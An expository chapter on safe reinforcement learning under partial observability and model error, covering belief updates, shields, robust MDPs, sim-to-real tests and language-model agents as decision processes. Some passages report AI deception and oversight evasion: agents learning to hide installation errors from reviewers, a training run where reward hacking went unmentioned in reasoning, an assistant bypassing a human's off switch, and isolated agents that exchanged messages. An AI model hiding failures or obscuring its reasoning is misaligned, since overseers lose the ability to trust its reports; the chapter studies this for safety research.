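The models so far mostly assume that both the agent and anyone who judges its behaviour see the whole state. A real robot observes only what its sensors detect, and a person checking its work often observes even less. The hidden part may be an object behind a wall or somebody else's plan, as in the gridworld where a friend, a foe or chance fills the boxes. The agent can then cause harm it could not foresee, and training can reward harm the person could not notice.

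### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and a function O(o | s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s. The state changes as in an MDP, but after each action the agent receives only an observation of the new state.

The agent can keep track of the state with a belief b, the probability it assigns to each state given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into

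b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N, with the sum over all states s.

The sum is the predicted probability that the state has become s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′) gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the constant N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot waits at the end of an aisle and cannot see whether a person is standing behind a shelf. It starts with a belief of 0.2 that someone is there. At each step, a person behind the shelf stays with probability 0.9, and if nobody is there, someone arrives with probability 0.05. The robot's microphone picks up a sound with probability 0.6 if a person is there and 0.1 if not.

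The prediction for the next step is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the robot hears nothing, its belief that a person is there becomes

0.22 × 0.4 / (0.22 × 0.4 + 0.78 × 0.9) = 0.088 / 0.79, or about 0.11.

If it hears a sound, the same calculation gives 0.132 / 0.21, or about 0.63. If three more silent steps follow the first, the belief falls to 0.070, then 0.052, then 0.044. However long the silence lasts, the belief never falls below about 0.039, because someone may have just arrived.

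### Limiting expected harm or excluding it

Suppose the robot will hit anyone behind the shelf if it drives past. A designer can limit the expected harm under the robot's belief. With a limit of 0.05 per drive, the robot waits for four silent steps, until its belief that someone is there has fallen to 0.044, and then goes. If its model is right, it hits a person on 4.4% of those drives, which the limit allows.

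A stricter rule forbids any action that is unsafe in some possible state, however unlikely that state is. The microphone can miss a person, so silence never proves that the space is empty. Under this rule the robot never drives past the shelf, so it delivers nothing if there is no other route.

A limit on expected harm can also block progress. Any limit below 0.039 keeps this robot waiting forever, because its belief never gets that low. To be both safe and useful, the robot needs a sensor that can show the space is empty, or an action that is safe in either case, such as driving slowly enough to stop.

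### Why good policies need memory

A constrained POMDP adds a cost and a budget to a POMDP, as a CMDP does to an MDP. An agent that ignores the past loses nothing in a CMDP but can lose a lot in a constrained POMDP. For example, suppose two warehouse robots both hear nothing at the current step. One also heard nothing at the previous step, so its belief is 0.070. The other heard a sound at the previous step, so its belief is 0.38. A policy that depends only on the latest observation has to treat these two situations alike.

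Older observations can matter in the same way, so the best policy may depend on the entire history of observations and actions. The belief contains everything relevant in the history, but it does not make planning easy, because every history may lead to a different belief. With four observations and four actions, a three-step plan has to specify one action at the start, one for each of the 4 possible observations after that, and one for each of the 16 possible pairs of observations. That makes 21 choices with four options each, so there are 4²¹ plans, or about 4.4 trillion.

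*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results about agents that cannot see the whole state. Exact planning is intractable in general, even when the agent knows the model. If the agent does not know the model, learning a nearly optimal policy takes exponentially many samples in the worst case.

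### Treating recent history as the state

The October 2026 paper by Zaccaria and colleagues replaces the full history with a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. Each possible window becomes a state of an ordinary CMDP. The reward and cost of a window are averages over the hidden states, weighted by a belief computed from the window alone, as if the run had begun at the start of the window.

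This works only if old observations stop mattering, so the paper assumes filter stability. Under this assumption, when two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − κ times what it was, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. A κ near 1 means that the influence of the past fades quickly. After l steps, the belief from the window differs from the belief from the full history by at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

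Assume that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. An error of (1 − κ)ˡ in the belief changes the expected reward of the current step by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation, which can shift the rest of the return by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ · γ/(1 − γ). Together these come to 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, which divides the bound by 1 − γ once more. The expected return and the expected cost in the window model are therefore each within

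δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

of their real values.

A policy that meets the budget d in the window model could exceed it in reality by up to δ(l). The designer can prevent this by planning with the tighter budget d − δ(l). This leaves enough room only if some policy stays below the real budget d by more than 2δ(l).

If κ = 0.5, beliefs move at least halfway together at each step, and with γ = 0.9, δ(l) = 200 × 0.5ˡ. Reducing the error to 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible return, requires a window of l = 11, where δ is 0.098. With four observations and four actions, there are 4¹² × 4¹¹ full-length windows, or about 7 × 10¹³. The algorithm's table has entries for every window, so at one byte per window it would fill 70 terabytes. If κ were 0.1, the window would need 73 actions, and there would be about 3 × 10⁸⁸ windows.

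Even the small warehouse example violates the assumption. Suppose one robot is certain that a person is behind the shelf and another assigns this a probability of 0.9. After one silent step, their beliefs are 0.80 and 0.66, so the distance between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.14. The beliefs eventually converge if the silence continues, and Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition that covers several steps at once. No such condition helps with facts that never change. If a robot learns at the start which of two identical bottles contains acid, that observation matters for the whole run but soon drops out of the window.

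The experiments used a 7 by 7 grid with a goal and some unsafe cells. The agent observed one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near hazard", instead of its position, and one time in ten the label was drawn at random. The budget for discounted visits to unsafe cells was 0.692. A planner that tracked the full belief earned 3.43 within this budget, while the best policy for an agent that observes its position earned 4.16, so partial observation reduced the return by 18%. The table gives averages over all the policies from 10,000 updates of the window algorithm.

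| Window length l | Full-length windows | Return | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

Longer windows improved both return and safety, but the average cost with the longest window was still a third over the budget. These runs used the original budget because nobody had calculated κ for the grid. The formula would have been of little use anyway, since at l = 4, δ(l) exceeds the entire budget unless κ is above 0.76. When the researchers lowered the budget by hand at l = 3, both the cost and the return fell.

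The theorem behind the algorithm is the first to bound both the shortfall in return and the excess cost after a finite number of updates in a constrained POMDP whose model the agent does not know. Both bounds apply to the average over all policies produced during training, so the final policy may still exceed the cost limit.

### Shields over the set of possible states

An ordinary shield blocks actions that a model shows to be unsafe, but it has to know the current state. In a POMDP, the shield can instead track the set of states that are still possible. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes how to update this set after each action and observation. The new set contains every state that the action could have led to from some state in the old set, provided that the observation can occur there. The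 designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

The shield allows an action only if it would keep the agent safe whichever state in the set is the true one. For the warehouse robot, the set always includes "person behind the shelf", so the shield never allows it to drive past. A camera that never misses a person would remove that state from the set whenever it shows nobody behind the shelf. The robot could then drive past if nobody can step into the aisle while it does so.

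The difficulty is the number of possible sets of states, which is 2³⁷ − 1, or about 137 billion, for an environment with 37 states. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block a dangerous exit. During a run, the agent may take only actions that all the smaller shields allow.

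They tested this on four kinds of grid problem with five deep learning algorithms. In one problem, the agent starts at an unknown position in a maze with traps and moves an unpredictable distance. In another, it must escape a faster robot that it can see only at close range.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs afterwards |
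|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Several smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The stricter rule did not stop the agents from making progress in these problems, and the shielded agents reached their goals more often. The agent can find a way to proceed safely whatever the hidden state is. In the escape problem, for example, it can scan the whole grid instead of moving, which narrows down the possible states. The shield ensures that the agent eventually reaches the goal, but does not limit how long this takes.

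Dividing the problem also saved time. A maze of 257 states took 6,314 seconds with one shield and 1,504 seconds with several. The paper describes the gain in problem size as two orders of magnitude, but its timings suggest a smaller gain. The largest problem that a single shield could handle had 10,368 states. Several shields handled one with 49,235 states and another with too many for the researchers to count.

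As with an ordinary shield, the guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen, such as a person entering the aisle through another door.

### Training with information the agent will not have later

A simulator can provide the position of every object during training, even if the robot will later have only a camera. Some methods use this extra information, which researchers call privileged, during training and then remove it. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safe reinforcement learning with world models, which are networks that learn to predict what happens next so that the agent can practise on imagined runs.

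PIGDreamer trains two world models at once, one from the camera images and one from the simulator's hidden state. The networks that estimate future reward and cost use both models. The policy uses only the camera model, whose internal description of a scene is trained to resemble one that includes the hidden state. After training, the robot keeps only the camera model and the policy.

On five tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite, with images of 64 by 64 pixels, the agent brought its safety violations close to zero and earned more reward than SafeDreamer, a similar agent without the extra information. Huang and colleagues also report a 136% improvement in performance on the Guard benchmark over other ways of using such information. Training took 28% longer than SafeDreamer's, compared with 69% longer for Scaffolder, a rival method.

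Most of the benefit came from teaching the camera model to infer the hidden state. Without this, the remaining extra information helped only slightly. The researchers also tried training a teacher with full information and having the camera agent imitate it, which did much worse. A teacher that can see behind the shelf drives past at full speed whenever the space is empty, but a student that cannot see behind it cannot tell when to copy this. Privileged information did not help on every task, and it cannot teach an agent to infer something that leaves no trace in its images.

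The paper also gives a theoretical argument that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. It proves that the best value attainable by an agent that sees the state is at least as high as the best attainable by one that has only observations. This makes sense for reward, since an agent that sees more can choose better. But the paper applies the same formula to cost, as if the agent were trying to maximise it. An agent trying to minimise cost can use the extra information to lower it. The warehouse robot's expected cost could be 0 if it saw behind the shelf, compared with 0.044 if it must rely on four silent steps. The theorem therefore does not establish that such agents underestimate risk, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

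### Feedback from a partial view

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares pairs of runs, an algorithm infers a reward that explains the choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The standard algorithm assumes the person saw each run in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the person sees only part of a run, such as a log file.

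In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. The algorithm does not account for this belief, so it learns the return each run appears to have rather than its actual return.

In one example, an agent installs software. If an installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log, but the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. The person overseeing the agent then sees an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried to install the software.

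Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 and looks the same with or without the command. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −7 because it is harder to repair, and skipping the installation is worth 0. Let p be the probability the person assigns to a hidden failure when they see an empty log. They then expect an empty log to be worth −7p.

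| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return at p = 0.2 | Apparent return at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.4 | −6.3 |
| Installs with normal messages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 | −0.15 |

With a trusting person, the agent learns to hide errors, even though hiding them has the lowest true return of the three options. In this example, hiding looks better than honest logging whenever p is below 5/7, or about 0.71. If the person is more suspicious, honest logging is again the best choice.

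Making the person more suspicious does not always solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, but the agent can switch on a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. If the person doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce the log every time.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong when each state always produces the same observation. For each run, define the overestimate as the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimate as the amount by which it falls short. On average,

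apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate.

If training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true return, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The paper calls an increase in the overestimate "deceptive inflation", as with hidden errors. It uses "overjustification" when the agent gives up true return to reduce the underestimate, as with the long log. The absent supervisor gridworld has a similar gap because its reward penalizes the shortcut only when the supervisor is present.

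*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which overseers can read to check its behaviour. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

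The theorem about apparent returns treats the person's belief as fixed while the agent's policy changes. If the person knew which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the average apparent return would equal the true one. A reviewer who learns that agents hide errors will trust empty logs less, which weakens the agent's incentive to hide them. But the reviewer cannot learn this from the log and has to discover it some other way first.

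A designer can also correct the algorithm by building the person's partial view into it. The algorithm then looks for a reward that would explain the choices of someone with the beliefs that view produces. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the two software tasks, using simulated people whose beliefs they knew. The standard algorithm missed the best policy in all four. The corrected one found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

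The remaining failure occurred because some outcomes always look alike. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the person's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors would fit those choices equally well, and an agent trained on it would again learn to hide errors. No amount of comparison data can rule out such a reward. The person needs to see more, at least some of the time, and the paper suggests combining a few laborious full checks with many easier partial ones.

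### An off switch when each side knows something different

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot never gains by bypassing a fully rational human, but this result assumes the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the robot each their own observation of a hidden state and shows that this can change the robot's best choice.

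In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has some code meant to delete a person's files. The code is written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the value shown below for both the person and the assistant, and not running it is worth 0.

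| Operating system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human agrees. The expected value of always asking is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

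They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any request is about modern code, and can agree on version 2.0, which is worth 5, and refuse on version 1.0, which avoids the crash. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other combination of policies does as well, yet under this one the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. In half of those cases it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed human would have stopped.

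Garber and colleagues prove that asking every time is among the best policies if the human knows everything the assistant knows, even when neither knows the full state. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask.

Between these extremes, better information for the human can make the assistant ask less. Suppose the human in the example did not know the version either. If the assistant always asked and the human always gave permission, the value would be (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = ½, and no other combination would be worth more. More information never lowers the best value the two can achieve. Here, telling the human the version raises it from ½ to 7/4, but only if the assistant stops asking about legacy code. A designer who counts how often an assistant asks for permission could therefore mistake an improvement for a loss of control, or mistake a human who approves everything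 for effective oversight.

Complete communication removes the conflict. If the assistant can report which version the code is for, the human can approve only the two combinations that work, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can ask every time. But the paper shows that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with none.

These results assume that feedback is free, that the game lasts one round and that both sides have the same goal. The last assumption makes the assistant's report trustworthy, because the assistant gains nothing from a false one. The software agent that learned to hide its errors gained apparent return by keeping the log empty, so a person would need some independent check on its reports before relying on them to decide when to switch it off.

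## When the real environment differs from the model

The parcel robot that takes the short route half the time breaks an average of 0.1 vases per delivery in the model, exactly its budget, because the short route breaks the vase with probability 0.2. If the stand in the real house is less steady and the probability there is 0.3, the same policy breaks 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 vases per delivery, which is 50% over budget. The original calculation is still correct for the model, but not for the real house.

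Every guarantee proved in a model is conditional in this way: if the transition probabilities are those of the model, the cost stays within the budget. In a single decision, a small error in the probabilities does little damage, but in a long run the errors can accumulate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a bound on how far a policy's expected cost in reality can exceed its cost in a simulator. If both start from the same states and each step costs at most 1, the bound is

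γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the average error in the next-state probabilities over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, the bound is 99, and the highest possible cost is 100. The actual difference in expected cost between the simulator and reality can come fairly close to this bound. Suppose a simulated robot never falls, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and then lies on the floor at a cost of 1 per step. The expected cost is 0 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

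### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition function the designer considers plausible. The designer looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise, over policies π, the lowest value of J(π) for any T in U.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how a designer might build the set of possible transition functions from data. The set could contain all functions within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a narrower margin for transitions that occur often in the data. Researchers often picture the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy and then an opponent called Nature picks the model.

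A robust CMDP also applies the worst case to the cost. The policy must satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d for every T in U.

If the parcel robot's chance of breakage on the short route could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the policy must stay within the limit even at 0.3. This requires 0.3p ≤ 0.1, where p is the probability of taking the short route. The robot can then take that route on at most one delivery in three, which gives a return of 7.33 instead of 8.

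| Real chance of breakage | Cost of the half-and-half policy | Cost of the one-third policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

If the real chance is 0.2, the robust policy gives up 0.67 points of return and leaves a third of the budget unused. If the real chance is 0.4, which is outside the set, even the robust policy exceeds the budget. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the robust value as a lower bound on the true value, but this holds only if the true model is in the set.

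The worst model for the reward may not be the worst for the cost. Suppose a door on the short route is open on between 20% and 60% of days. An open door speeds up the delivery but lets in a draught that can knock over the vase. A robust CMDP uses 20% to calculate the reward and 60% to calculate the cost, although no house can have both rates. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, points out that this rules out the standard robust method of planning on one combined score. Ganguly's algorithm reduces the worst-case cost while any constraint is violated, and otherwise increases the worst-case reward.

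Grand-Clément shows that even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given value is NP-hard when the uncertain probabilities in different states can depend on each other. Most robust planning algorithms therefore assume rectangularity, which means the probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, vary independently of the rest.

Rectangularity makes planning easier but more pessimistic. Suppose one of two hallways has a freshly polished floor and nobody knows which. The robot breaks an object with probability 0.3 in the polished hallway and 0.1 in the other. A trip through both breaks 0.4 objects on average, whichever hallway is polished. A rectangular set that allows either hallway to be polished also allows both to be polished at once, so its worst case is 0.6 objects.

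Without rectangularity, memory can help an agent that sees the whole state, because the agent can learn from past transitions which model is true. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, but the agent does not know which is which. With γ = 0.9 and a reward possible on every second step, tossing a coin each time guarantees an expected return of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only for the first choice and then always takes the rewarded action guarantees 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74.

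### Errors that no set of probabilities covers

An uncertainty set contains different probabilities for the same list of states, so it cannot account for anything important that the list leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model records where the robot is and whether it is pushing the box, but does not include the rug, so the robot dirties the rug by pushing the box over it. A side-effect penalty calculated from these states would not count the damage either.

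Saisubramanian and colleagues let such an agent learn about the damage after deployment. People give feedback on its actions, a program learns a penalty from it, and the agent plans again with the task as its first priority. The agent may give up a set amount of task reward, called the slack, to reduce the damage. If the damage is avoidable, the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid it is the difference between the best task reward with all actions allowed and the best with the harmful ones forbidden.

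The experiments used two tasks on 15 by 15 grids. In one, pushing a box over certain surfaces carried a penalty of 5 or 10. In the other, a car that drove fast through a puddle received a penalty of 5, or 10 if it splashed a pedestrian. When the state included the surfaces, puddles and pedestrians, 500 exact answers about randomly chosen actions reduced the damage considerably. Correcting the agent as it acted took even less feedback, but someone had to watch it constantly.

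The researchers then removed those features from the state, and the agents learned much less. For example, if a third of the floor is rug and pushing a box over it carries a penalty of 10, an agent whose state omits the surface gets conflicting feedback about what looks like the same action. Its best estimate is a penalty of 3.3 for every push, so the shortest path still looks best, even if it crosses the rug. More feedback makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help the agent avoid the rug.

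In that situation it may be easier to change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose environment shaping, in which a person looks at sample runs and makes small changes, such as removing the rug. Their algorithm guarantees that the agent can still do its task within the slack and that the damage is no worse than before, but not that the damage falls to an acceptable level.

A wrong model can also mislead the person who writes the reward. In *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), one of two switches takes a robot to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused them. The designer rewards pressing the switch that seems safe, so the robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that sometimes no reward function produces the wanted behaviour in both the designer's model and the robot's.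 But the example depends on rewarding the switch press. If the reward were for reaching the safe state, the robot would press the correct switch in either model.

Drift causes a different problem, because the usual robust MDP assumes that the true model stays fixed, whereas a real stand loosens with age. A policy that has adapted to the old conditions may do badly in the new ones, like the agents in the shifted lava world. Suppose the two actions in Grand-Clément's example swap roles after the first round. The agent that remembers what worked gets no reward after that round, so its expected return falls to 0.45, while the agent that keeps tossing a coin still has an expected return of 2.37.

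People and other machines may also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Once pedestrians learn that a self-driving car always brakes, they may step out in front of it three times as often. If the risk per crossing stays the same, the number of accidents triples. An MDP cannot represent this without adding the pedestrians' expectations to the state, because its transition probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy. A robust set could include every way pedestrians might behave, but its worst case might then be so bad that the car never moves.

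The real environment also does not reset between deliveries. If the vase is irreplaceable and the robot uses its full budget, a 0.1 chance of breaking the vase on each delivery, there is only a 12% chance that the vase is still intact after twenty deliveries.

### Results from robots and vehicles

In 2021, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges for reinforcement learning on real systems, including limited data, delays between an action and its effect, safety constraints, and environments that are partly hidden or change over time. Their benchmark adds such difficulties to simulated robots.

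Most safe policies for robots are still trained in simulators, where accidents do no damage. The usual way to prepare them for reality is domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator with different values for properties such as friction. A cost limit then applies to the average cost over these versions. If the parcel robot trained with breakage chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 equally often, the average would be 0.2 and the best policy would again be half-and-half. That policy would exceed the limit if the real chance were 0.3.

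*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the cost wherever versions of the simulator disagree about what happens next. The paper proves that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that depends on the difference between simulated and real dynamics. Calculating that term requires real data, so the method instead uses the disagreement multiplied by a weight λ. If the difference is bounded and λ is large enough, the penalty is at least as large as the term. But if every version leaves out the same effect, they may agree and all be wrong.

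The SPiDR experiments used policies trained only in simulation and ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. It also did the task better on the car, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, an earlier robust method called RAMU followed commands without falling in only 12% of trials, while SPiDR never fell.

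This is good evidence about average costs, but five or ten trials are too few to rule out rare accidents.

Tests like these are still uncommon. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that researchers have tested constrained methods mostly on simulated benchmarks, and calls their use on real humanoid robots an open challenge. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a simulated robot for work on the Moon violated each of its soft limits at most 0.08% of the time across 4,096 simulated environments, but that figure doesn't account for errors in the simulator.

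*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) compares how a safety filter performs in simulation and on a real robot. The filter corrects each command before it reaches the motors. In simulation, the policy alone exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times per second, and the filter eliminated all violations. On the real robot, the joints still sometimes exceeded their speed limits, probably because the filter sets torque directly, while speed also depends on how the real machine responds.

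Counting human interventions makes the gap between the model and the real environment easier to judge. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tested two simulation-trained driving policies on a full-scale vehicle, using the same transfer process for both. In one scenario, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of 20 trials with the first policy and 4 of 20 with the second. The second policy had also done better in simulation, so the simulation results predicted which policy was safer. Even so, four interventions in 20 trials is far too many for unsupervised driving.

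Results from a real vehicle also may not hold when conditions change. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that learned on real roads while a person took over when necessary. Takeovers became rarer between 10,000 and 40,000 training steps, but the low rate at 40,000 applied only to emptier roads. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and had fallen again by 60,000 steps.

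### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess do not rely on the simulator for safety. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe base policy is already running in the real environment. It uses recorded runs of that policy to estimate a new policy's cost, and deploys the new policy only if the estimate is low enough.

Suppose the parcel robot's base policy takes the short route on 20% of deliveries, and the real chance of breakage is 0.3. Its cost is 0.06, within the budget. The simulator uses a chance of 0.2, which yields the half-and-half policy. That policy takes the short route 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often, so Dejavu counts each vase the base policy breaks as 2.5 vases. The weighted average cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.15, the new policy's true cost, so Dejavu rejects the policy without running it.

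An average over a few deliveries could be misleadingly low, so Dejavu uses an upper confidence bound that remains valid however often the designer checks it. It also divides the total allowed chance of error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of that total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying a policy over the limit was at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the starting policy was already unsafe.

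A bad simulator cannot invalidate this guarantee, but it increases the amount of data needed for testing. The paper gives a lower bound on the average amount of data that a successful test needs. In the parcel example, if the test has a 5% chance of error, approving a policy that takes the short route 25% of the time, with a true cost of 0.075, requires at least about 800 deliveries on average. A policy that takes it 30% of the time has a cost of 0.09, which is closer to the limit, and requires at least 7,300 on average.

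The new policy must also stay close to the base policy. If the base policy never took the short route, its data would contain no information about that route. In longer tasks, the weights multiply across steps, so if the new policy is 10% more likely than the base policy to take the recorded action at each of 100 steps, the final weight is about 14,000.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, using one simulator as the real environment and a deliberately optimistic one for training. Dejavu met its guarantee in all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe, but it earned less and needed its penalty tuned for each environment. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. Dejavu has not yet been tested on a physical system, and its proof assumes that the environment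 can be reset and that its dynamics never change.

### Language-model agents as decision processes

A language model can also be written as an MDP in two common ways. For a chatbot that gives one reply, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. For an agent that uses software tools, a task has many steps and the state includes everything the tools can reach.

| Part of the model | Single reply | Agent with tools | Where the mapping breaks |
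|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The conversation, plus files, accounts and websites | The agent sees only part of it |
| Action | The reply | A message or a tool call | One call can start a program that does thousands of other things |
| Transition | None | How software and people respond | Software changes and people adapt |
| Episode | One reply | One task | Emails, edited files and saved notes outlast the task |
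| Cost | A harm score for the reply | A harm score for each action or its results | Harm may appear later, and the agent may be able to alter the record |

The episode is the part of the formal model that matches real environments least well. A training environment can restore every file after each task, but a reset can't undo a real email. Episodes may not be independent either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they exchanged messages. A statistical guarantee like Dejavu's, which assumes that runs are independent, would not apply to them.

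For single replies, researchers have used the constrained formalism directly. Wang and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected score r(x, y) of reply y to prompt x, minus a KL penalty with weight β. The constrained version adds a cost c and a budget d:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains a model in this way. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained one network to predict the reward and another to predict the cost. A Lagrange multiplier set the balance between reward and cost during training. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from about 53% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to about 2.5%.

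The constraint is weaker than that result suggests, because it limits an average. The cost network gives harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If 95 replies score −1 and five score +10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of 0.

The average also depends on the prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of ordinary requests and 50% of deliberate attacks. If 2% of the training prompts are attacks, the overall rate is about 2%. If attacks make up 20% of real prompts, the rate is almost 11%, although the model has not changed. With single replies, the distribution of starting states can be wrong even though there are no transition probabilities to get wrong. A robust constraint would have to hold for the worst plausible mixture of prompts.

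### How to read a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee may cover a single model, a set of models, or the real environment as it was when the data were collected. It does not apply if the agent will work in any other environment, so readers need to know what the guarantee covers before relying on it.

Whether a safety guarantee holds in the real environment depends partly on whether it limits actions or outcomes. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a medical agent with a maximum drug dose and a limit on the risk of death. A program can enforce the dose limit by rejecting larger doses, whatever the patient's condition, but this protects the patient only if the maximum dose is safe. The limit on the risk of death depends on a model of how patients respond, so it can fail if that model is wrong.

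Guarantees also differ in whether they apply during training or only afterwards, and in whether they limit an average or hold every time. The table shows both for SPiDR, Dejavu and a shield computed from a designer's abstraction.

| Question | SPiDR | Dejavu | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which environments? | Those close enough to the simulated ones | The one where the base policy runs, while it stays the same | All that fit the abstraction |
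| Which costs? | Total of a written cost function | Total of a written cost function | Violations of a written rule |
| When? | After training in simulation | For every policy deployed | During training and afterwards |
| Average or every time? | Average | Average, with a small chance of error | Every time |
| Who checked the assumptions? | The researchers, indirectly, in a few real trials | The researchers, in simulation only | The designer, if anyone |

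The last question is often the hardest to answer, because many assumptions, such as a limit on the difference between simulation and reality, produce no sign in the data when they fail. A designer can check others during use. Dejavu caps its weights to keep the calculation stable, and its proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. In the parcel example, a cap of 1.5 would reduce the estimated cost of the half-and-half policy from 0.15 to 0.09, so the unsafe policy would look safe. But the average weight, which should be 1, would fall to 0.8, and a designer who checked it would know not to trust the test.
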